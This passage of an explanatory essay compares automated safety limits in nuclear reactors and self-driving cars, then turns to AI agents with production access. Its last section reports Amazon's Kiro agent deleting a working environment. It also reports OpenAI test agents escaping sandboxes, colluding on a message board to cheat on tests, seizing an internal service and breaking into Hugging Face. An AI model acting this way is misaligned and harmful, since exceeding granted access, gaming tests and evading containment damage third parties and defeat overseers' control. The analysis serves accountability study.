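
combined error = √(a² + b² + c²)

Errors of 12, 8 and 9 psi, for example, add up to 29 but combine to 17, which would leave 13 psi of the gap as a margin. Errors known to push in one direction are added afterwards in full. These numbers are invented, because Westinghouse treats the real ones as proprietary and leaves them out of the public version, so outsiders can see the setting and the limit but can't repeat the calculation. Westinghouse aims to cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence, and reports a positive margin for every trip it analyzed.

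The rods take a couple of seconds to fall, and the pressure may keep rising in the meantime. To allow for this delay, the 2,405 psi in the analysis also has to be far enough below the pressure that would threaten the reactor's cooling system.

Settings can also drift. Technicians at Beaver Valley may leave the pressure trip up to 4 psi from its nominal value. If it is off by more than that, they have to recalibrate it or declare that channel inoperable, which limits how the plant may run.

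### What the license requires

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*, sets out the limits that a reactor's license must contain. The three most important kinds are these:

| Limit | What it fixes | What the company must do if the plant fails to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The furthest a quantity such as pressure may go without threatening the barriers that hold in radioactivity | Shut down, notify the NRC, find the cause, and wait for the NRC's permission to restart |
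| Limiting safety system setting | The value at which automatic equipment acts, chosen so that it corrects the problem before the plant reaches a safety limit | If the equipment doesn't work as required, take appropriate action, which may include shutting down, then notify the NRC and find the cause |
| Limiting condition for operation | The least that the equipment must be able to do for the plant to run safely | Shut down, or follow a remedy that the license allows |

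The license also specifies tests and inspections. A newer licensing route, in Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operating limits as well.

A reactor that shuts down automatically at its trip setting hasn't broken a safety limit. But if the pressure goes past a safety limit, the company loses the right to run the reactor until the NRC is satisfied, even if nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped. A 1,000-megawatt plant selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would lose $960,000 in revenue a day. The company therefore has to explain itself to a regulator that can impose a large cost immediately, whereas Citigroup kept trading through years of criticism from its regulator.

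A company applying for a license must also submit a summary of the reasons for its proposed limits, so an explanation exists before anything goes wrong.

### Who can change a setting

The reactor's supplier often does the calculations, but the company that will hold the license proposes the settings and the NRC decides whether to approve them. For the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, a later *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Trozzo, Williams and colleagues, 2006) gives preliminary calculations based on typical instrument errors. Each plant must check these against its final design before loading fuel.

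Even a small change to a trip setting can require a formal application. The Omaha Public Power District, which owned the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, asked the NRC to amend its license to raise the highest permitted value of a power trip from 107% to 109%. Uneven coolant flow was distorting one measurement of the reactor's power, and the company wanted to avoid needless trips. By contrast, staff at Citigroup tripled the threshold of a trading control, and nobody reviewed it for two years.

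Making a setting stricter is easier. The license wording that Westinghouse drafted for Beaver Valley would let the plant on its own move a trip setting in the safe direction, as long as it also moved the permitted tolerance. This asymmetry seems sensible, since an overly strict setting usually reduces electricity output rather than safety.

A company can also weaken protection without changing a setting, by relying on operators to do something that wasn't part of the plant's approved design. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the company found in 1995 that an emergency pipe might not deliver enough cooling water after an earthquake. It decided that operators would shut off nonessential equipment to save water, and that they would have time to do so because a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would last at least an hour. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the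 agency concluded that this changed the basis of the plant's design and raised safety questions it had never reviewed, and it took enforcement action.

### The first half hour

Designers have to decide how soon after an accident begins they can rely on people to help. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant to need no human intervention for approximately 30 minutes. In ONR's guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), this period begins when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. The Western European regulators' association also uses 30 minutes but counts from the event that caused the problem. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

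Suppose a tank holds enough emergency cooling water for 50 minutes. Operators need 12 minutes to understand the problem and 10 to connect another supply, so they would probably finish by minute 22. In the safety analysis, designers can't assume that operators start connecting the other supply before minute 30, so the assumed finish is minute 40, ten minutes before the tank runs dry. If the tank held only 35 minutes of water, the designers would normally have to enlarge it or make the connection automatic.

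Operators may act within the first 30 minutes, but the plant's safety shouldn't depend on it. ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure doesn't come from a systematic study of how long operators need. It is a design principle based on the idea that people make the most mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. ONR allows exceptions when there is little to diagnose. For instance, a crane driver who hears an alarm only has to stop the crane. Owners of older plants can also argue, case by case, for relying on earlier human action.

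The United States considered a time rule for more than twenty years and never adopted one. NRC's *Item B-17* traces the question to 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. NRC staff assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators would fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On those assumptions, automating an early action would make failure a hundred times less likely. But the staff estimated that new criteria would cost the industry and the NRC a total of $72 million, and they admitted that their comparison of benefits to cost could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

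In 1995, NRC staff proposed to settle the matter by endorsing an industry standard on operators' response times. The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, objected because they couldn't review the standard's technical basis, as they recalled in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). Their objection was reasonable, since nobody can judge a boundary without knowing the reasons for it. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, reasoning that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with it. The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time for each manual action.

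American plants justify each human action separately. The NRC's 1997 notice repeats earlier guidance that an operator can't substitute for the automatic protection of a safety limit. It also describes a 1996 change to the emergency procedures at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey. Operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak to switch the emergency cooling system to a different source of water. The NRC found that the company hadn't justified the new procedure. The company's simulator couldn't reproduce the failure of an important valve, so nobody had tested whether a crew could finish in time if that valve failed.

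### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was shut, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close.

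A tripped reactor still needs cooling, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started pumps that injected emergency cooling water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the reactor's pressure. A rising level normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water, and their training had stressed not to let the tank fill up, so within a few minutes they cut back the injection.

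The reactor was losing water, but steam forming inside it kept the pressurizer full, and no instrument measured the water level in the core. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak.

The automatic system had responded correctly, but the operators supervising it overruled it. In the terms of *The Responsibility Vacuum*, they had the authority to reduce the injection but lacked the capacity to judge whether they should. Under ONR's current principles, operators should be able to start a safety system, but not to disable or weaken one that is working correctly while a signal still requires it. They must still be free to act if the system fails, so the design has to distinguish a system that has failed from one that the operators have misunderstood, a distinction the operators at Three Mile Island couldn't make themselves.

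### How the Kemeny Commission divided the fault

President Carter appointed an inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, concluded that inappropriate operator action was the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. But it listed reasons for that action, including poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and attributed these to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC. Given all these deficiencies, it wrote, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

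One of the earlier incidents closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the supplier urged the company to give its customers clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

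One of the utility's own operators complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the Kemeny Commission found that the utility did nothing in response. During the accident, the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed.

The utility was legally responsible for everything from the plant's design to its operators' training, but the Kemeny Commission found that in practice utilities could rely heavily on their suppliers and the NRC. The control room seemed to be a compromise among the utility, its parent company, the engineering firm and the reactor's supplier, and the NRC had paid it very little attention. Witnesses gave contradictory accounts of how the conditions were chosen under which the containment, the building around the reactor, would seal itself. A company can thus be legally responsible for the conditions that trigger an automatic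 action even when nobody can clearly explain why those conditions were chosen.

According to the Kemeny Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it hadn't made overall safety its first priority. If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each of them without solving it. Prior approval is a much weaker safeguard if the body granting it is mainly trying to get plants running.

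The blogger Jack Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, complains that both this report and a second one, which the NRC funded, "tread very lightly" on accountability. Spreading fault more widely does leave each party with less to answer for, but blaming the operators alone would have left the misleading light and the poor training in place for the next crew. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later drew partly on this accident for her idea of the moral crumple zone.

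### Why the arrangement works, and what it costs

Reactor trips are unusually well suited to enforced boundaries. Beaver Valley lists only about twenty trip functions, most based on simple quantities such as pressure, flow and voltage. Engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate what will happen if the reactor trips at a given value. One licensed company is accountable for the plant, which changes slowly enough that a careful analysis remains valid for years.

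Shutting down is also nearly always safer than continuing to run, so an unnecessary shutdown does little harm. However, a reactor that has shut down is safe only if the plant can remove the heat its fuel still produces. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

This approach has considerable drawbacks. Every needless trip takes a large power station off the grid, and companies pay for the analysis, testing and applications that go into each setting. Improvements are slow too. Between 1983 and 1986, Salem's owner first proposed partly automating its cooling switchover, and it took until 1989 to resolve discrepancies in the design. Detailed rules can also distract people from dangers that the rules don't mention. The Kemeny inquiry warned, in its findings on the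 Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that the volume of regulations tended to narrow the industry's attention.

Other automatic systems lack some of these conditions. A broker can usually stop trading without endangering anyone and is clearly responsible for its limits. But its customers' trading changes from day to day, and no regulator approves each limit in advance. The physics of a power grid is well understood, but a grid has many owners and no equivalent of a safe shutdown, since disconnecting one plant can push the rest of the grid closer to a blackout.

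A car on a public road must respond to far more than twenty measurable quantities, and stopping suddenly in a fast lane can cause a crash. An AI agent that works on computer systems can often pause safely, but no short list of measurements shows whether its next command will do harm. Its developer may also replace the underlying model several times a year, so a regulator that spent two years approving limits for one version might finish after the company had stopped using it.

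## Self-driving vehicles, a formula for blame and a statute that names who answers

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, which had put an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

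A few months earlier, engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, had published a formula for deciding which car is at fault in a collision. Britain passed a law in 2024 that makes a named company responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives, though much of it was not yet in force in late 2026.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did. The times below come from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

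| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second pause begins |
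| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at about 39 mph |

The sensors had detected the woman by 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 74 meters away. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in a little over 40 meters, even within the limits Uber had placed on its braking. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was moving across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

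Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded until the pause had ended. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely, not if it would merely reduce the impact.

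The pause probably did less harm than the errors before it. Uber had capped the car's braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. If it had started braking immediately, with 1.2 seconds left, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph.

A separate safety system might have saved her. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors.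 Even so, the factory system was a safeguard that didn't depend on Uber's software classifying the woman correctly. Uber gave it up and relied on a person's supervision instead.

### The operator and the company

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the center console, and records showed it was streaming a television program. A camera in the car showed her looking toward the console for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

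The operator had completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that rarely needs them. Uber had made this more likely by cutting operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked its recordings to see whether operators were watching the road.

The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross where she did. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

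In 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She had neglected her job, but she also fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. Uber had settled with relatives of the victim soon after the crash and had sold its self-driving division before the operator's case ended. Because there was no trial, nobody from Uber had to explain in court why the software waited a second before braking, or why the company thought one operator was enough.

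### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that a company can't prove its cars are safe just by driving them a long way. They estimate that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and think the public would expect a machine to be a thousand times safer. Testing whether a car meets that standard would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. The company would have to start again after any change to the software that plans the car's driving.

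"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which a car can check while it drives. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a collision. No rule can guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a highway can't stop the others from hitting it. Tort law imposes a duty to take reasonable care when one could harm others, and RSS translates this duty of care into distances and accelerations.

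When one car follows another, the rules work like this:

1. A formula gives the smallest safe gap between the two cars.
2. If the gap becomes smaller than that, the situation is dangerous.
3. The car behind then has a short time to respond, after which it must brake with at least a stated force until the gap is safe again.
4. If a collision follows, whichever car failed to respond properly is responsible.

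The formula for the smallest safe gap, d, is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the front car
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b is the least force with which the rear car will then brake, measured as deceleration
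- B is the greatest force with which the front car might brake, also measured as deceleration

The terms with ρ² and v_r ρ add up to the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, assuming it speeds up during that time. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop from its higher speed. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car keeps moving while it brakes.

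Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. The rear car responds in 1 second and might accelerate at 3 m/s² until then. The front car might brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more. The safe gap is:

25 + 1.5 + 98 − 39.1 ≈ 85 meters

If the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls from 98 to about 65 meters, and the safe gap is about 53 meters. A car following at 60 meters would then be driving properly. Under the first assumption, the same car would be too close and would have to brake, and if it didn't and hit the car in front, it would be at fault.

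With the shorter gap of 53 meters, the rear car must be able to brake harder, at 6 m/s². Worn tires or a wet road may prevent that, and then 53 meters won't be enough. Whoever chooses the braking rate is therefore also guaranteeing that the car's condition and the weather will allow it.

### What the formula leaves out

The safe gap also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If it might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap in the original example rises from 85 to 93 meters. If it might stop instantly, the gap rises to about 125 meters, which would be very cautious but make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and that a collision can happen if the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes.

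In that case, the front car has broken the rules of RSS, which limit how hard it may brake. Taken literally, this would put a driver who brakes as hard as possible to avoid a child at fault for being hit from behind. A court would probably disagree. The formula is a sensible way to program a following car but less convincing as a complete account of blame.

RSS also has rules for pedestrians. A car may assume that someone waiting at a red light will stay on the sidewalk, and isn't responsible if that person steps out when the car is too close to stop. But if someone enters the road at a safe distance, the car must brake even if it has priority. The woman in Tempe was already on the road when the radar detected her, and the car was roughly 110 meters away. At that speed, a car braking at the more cautious figure of 4 m/s² needs about 88 meters to respond and stop for something stationary.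 By the logic of RSS, Uber's car should have braked and was responsible for the collision.

But RSS would not necessarily have made it brake. The formula depends on where the woman is and where she might go, and Uber's software kept getting this wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and recommend at least two independent systems for detecting every object. A limit on the car's driving gives little protection if it uses the same wrong information about the road as the software it is supposed to restrain.

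### Who chooses the numbers

Mathematicians can check the formula but can't determine the right values to put into it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that cars following the RSS rules won't collide when one drives behind another. The proof assumes both cars stay within their stated limits on braking and acceleration. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS tries to separate assertive from aggressive driving, and that this distinction depends on what a particular society accepts.

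Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers in RSS, but that has mostly not happened. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, that developed partly from this work. It lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but doesn't prescribe the values. Researchers have also tried to calibrate RSS using recordings of human drivers, including in work cited by *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic. This could help self-driving cars fit in better with traffic, but it could also make them follow too closely, as many people do.

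For now, the developer usually chooses the numbers, much as US brokers choose their own trading limits. A broker's limits mainly protect the broker and its market, but the people most affected by a car's following distance include the occupants of the car in front, who have no relationship with the developer and cannot know which value it chose.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has dealt with fault by assigning legal roles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorize a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, according to the legal definition quoted in Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. A car that needs an operator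 to watch the road, as Uber's did, therefore doesn't qualify.

Every authorized vehicle must have an authorized self-driving entity, the company that puts the vehicle forward for authorization. This may be the vehicle's manufacturer or the software's developer. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, the entity takes general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test for self-driving.

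Some vehicles can drive themselves for only part of a journey. The person who could take over is called the user in charge. Under the Act, this person is not guilty of an offense for the way the vehicle drives itself, with some exceptions, but still has other duties, such as keeping the vehicle roadworthy. If a vehicle can complete the journey without anyone ready to take over, a licensed operator oversees it instead.

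The user in charge may have to resume driving after a transition demand. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the transport safety group PACTS, describes this as a timed demand to take control. The user's immunity generally ends when the time runs out. If the limit is ten seconds, a car traveling at 25 m/s covers 250 meters while the user puts down a book, looks around and works out what is happening. The user would not be criminally liable for a collision after nine seconds, but might be for one after eleven. Someone has to choose that limit, just as someone has to choose the braking force in the formula.

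The operator in Tempe had a fifth of a second between the alarm and the impact. The British immunity still wouldn't have protected her, because it applies only in an authorized vehicle. Safety drivers in test cars, who are the people most likely to supervise an unfinished system, have to monitor the road and so remain in much the same legal position as any other driver.

The immunity also applies only to criminal liability. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that insurers will pay victims under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. An injured person therefore does not have to prove what went wrong in the software before receiving money.

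### The careful and competent driver

National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* reports that self-driving vehicles will have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, note that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, who may be tired or distracted.

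The government has drafted ten principles to explain what this means in practice. For example, vehicles should predict hazards, adapt to the weather and interact safely with vulnerable road users. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology industry's trade association, welcomes the decision to base the principles on behavior instead of numerical targets. Without such targets, developers can find different safe designs, but officials will have to judge a developer's choice to leave 53 meters or 85 when they authorize the vehicle.

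The government can attach limits to an authorization. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says the authorization must specify how each self-driving feature starts and stops, and where and in what circumstances the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. An authorization might cover motorways in daylight but not city streets. These limits are easier to state than a rule for every hazard, and an outsider can more easily check whether the vehicle stayed within them.

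The government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorization. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* lists the grounds, which include breaking a condition of the authorization, committing a traffic infraction and no longer meeting the self-driving test. The government can also suspend an authorization temporarily if it only suspects a problem. A suspension could cost a company with thousands of identical vehicles much more than a fine. The Act also provides a procedure for cases where an authorized company has ceased to exist and would leave vehicles on the road with nobody to answer for them.

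The Act also creates inspectors who can investigate incidents. Like the NTSB, they are supposed to reduce future risks, not establish blame. Witnesses may speak more openly to an investigator who isn't looking for someone to punish. But a different body has to decide on sanctions, and it needs to be willing to act on what the inspectors find.

### What was in force by late 2026

Most of this system was still untested. The consultation on the ten principles closed in September 2026, and Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect. techUK expected a consultation on the rest of the regulatory framework around the end of the year. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* gives 2027 as the government's target for putting the whole framework into effect.

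The government moved sooner on taxis and buses. In April 2026, it presented regulations to Parliament that let companies apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). Several companies were testing vehicles in London and hoped to start services before the end of the year. As of October, no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

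The government grants these permits, but a service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. TfL has no say over testing. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to have the power to license services. It had heard of vehicles hesitating or making unexpected maneuvers, and it wasn't convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets. Its complaint is largely about whom the companies must answer to. A company could satisfy a national regulator while blocking a busy junction every morning, and TfL might have little power to object once it had given its consent.

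From 7 January 2027, companies won't be allowed to use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to promote a vehicle that the government hasn't authorized, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). People who wrongly believe a car can drive itself may stop watching the road, and would then be criminally liable for something the advertising had encouraged.

### California's notices

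For years, California police had no driver to cite when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation has been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to the manufacturers, describes the rules in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

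The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV will then investigate and decide whether the manufacturer needs to fix anything. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The notice is not a ticket, and Wheelfront, a motoring website, complains that it carries no fine. A $300 fine can change how a person drives, but a company with a large fleet could treat it as a minor expense. A demand for an explanation, backed by the possible loss of its permit, gives the company a better reason to find the fault and correct it in every car.

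Officers can issue the notices only for violations they see, so the notices are not a random sample. Officers are more likely to notice a car running a red light than one that regularly follows too closely. Still, if officers in several cities report the same mistake, the DMV can ask about the software behind it. The DMV would learn less if it closed each notice separately, as a traffic court would.

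### Whether naming a company is enough

Both systems specify who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard and with what consequence.

| | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Authorized self-driving entity | Manufacturer |
| To whom | Secretary of State for Transport | DMV |
| For what | Whether the vehicle still drives safely and legally | An alleged traffic violation |
| By what standard | Careful and competent driver | Traffic law |
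| Possible consequence | Sanctions, or loss of authorization | Repairs, or loss of permit |

The British law goes beyond liability, since a law that only required insurers to compensate victims would leave most of the British column empty. It also improves on the situation in Tempe, where the operator faced criminal charges but no regulator had the power to approve or reject the company's design for the system.

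However, naming a company doesn't guarantee that it will give a useful explanation. When the British government planned its safety principles, it decided that explainability didn't need its own principle, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. Officials could still ask for explanations under other parts of the framework. But if they look only at how a vehicle behaves in tests, they may never learn that its software waits a second before braking, or why it does.

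Responsibility can also be unclear when more than one company is involved. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a hypothetical automated truck that returns to its depot with mud on a sensor. Nobody cleans the sensor before the truck leaves again at five in the morning, and the truck fails to detect another vehicle properly. The fleet's operator should have checked the sensor, but the self-driving entity could perhaps have designed the software to refuse to drive with a dirty one. Each could blame the other, as the grid operator and generating companies did in Spain. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring them to agree beforehand on who checks the sensors and how much dirt should keep a truck in the depot.

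Investigators will need the vehicle's data to settle such disputes, and even to establish whether a person or the software was driving. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes insurers' access to this data as one of the most significant unresolved issues. Without that access, the company best able to explain a crash would also control most of the evidence.

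The company is also not the person who chose the vehicle's settings. A named executive could be required to certify the most important ones, as brokers' chief executives certify their firms' controls, though Knight's defective certificate shows that a signature can mean little. It would be more useful to make each developer record its assumptions about braking, response times and pauses, and its reasons for them, before the vehicle goes on the road. After a collision, a regulator could compare the assumed braking force with the car's actual performance and ask the people who chose the number why they thought it was safe.

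## AI agents with access to production computer systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company took a week after the break-in ended to work out that its own agents were responsible. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November.

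A production system is one that a business and its customers use, not a copy for testing. An AI agent with access to one can delete data, change settings or interrupt a service, much as an employee can. Its limits are mostly access settings and barriers between computers, and people choose both.

### What changes when the system is an agent

A relay can do little more than tell a breaker to open, whereas an agent can do most of what a person could do at a keyboard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out that step, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next one. ("Planning" here means only that the output resembles a person's plan.)

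An agent with just 20 commands could carry out about 10 trillion different ten-command sequences. Real agents can also write new programs, so nobody can list their possible actions in advance the way engineers could list the trip functions at Beaver Valley. Instead, the people who deploy an agent have to restrict what it can reach. Permissions determine what its account may read, change or delete. Isolation, also called sandboxing, cuts its computer off from other systems, often including the internet.

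An agent also pursues a goal, so if it can't finish its task one way, it may try another. A faulty trading program may resend an order that a broker's check has rejected, but it won't look for another way to trade. An agent's boundary therefore has to withstand a search for gaps. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a gap, an agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through. If 1,200 agents make 100 attempts each, they will find a gap about twelve times on average, and if they can exchange messages, one success may let all of them through.

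### Amazon's coding agent

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's cloud computing services had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

Amazon publicly disputed the report. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any programming tool or with changes made by hand. It also said the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region.

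Both accounts can be true, because the newspaper mostly described what the agent did and Amazon mostly described why it was able to do it. Similarly, a relay can disconnect a line because an engineer gave it the wrong setting.

They do disagree about whether it mattered that an AI agent was involved. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but a person may have been less likely to do so. Suppose an engineer makes a destructive mistake once in 100,000 changes and an agent does so once in 1,000. Giving the agent the same permissions is then a hundred times riskier. An access setting that a company has tolerated for years because its engineers are careful may be a bad setting for an agent.

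It is also unclear who made the "user error". It could have been the engineer who started the agent, whoever configured the access, or the managers who let agents work with an engineer's permissions. Blaming the engineer would be like blaming Citigroup's trader for the missing limit on baskets. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review for access to production systems, which suggests that it saw the problem as more than one engineer's carelessness. Outsiders have only anonymous sources and a short reply from the company, so they can't tell who chose the setting or why.

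### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running a set of tests called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

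| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices unauthorized internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes the service offline |
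| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

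METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help each other cheat on the tests, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers publicly.

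Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from the attack, which the state of California says lasted about two and a half days. That would average one action every 12 seconds. A person could have glanced at each action in that time but could hardly have understood it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used its own AI to detect and analyze most of the intrusion.

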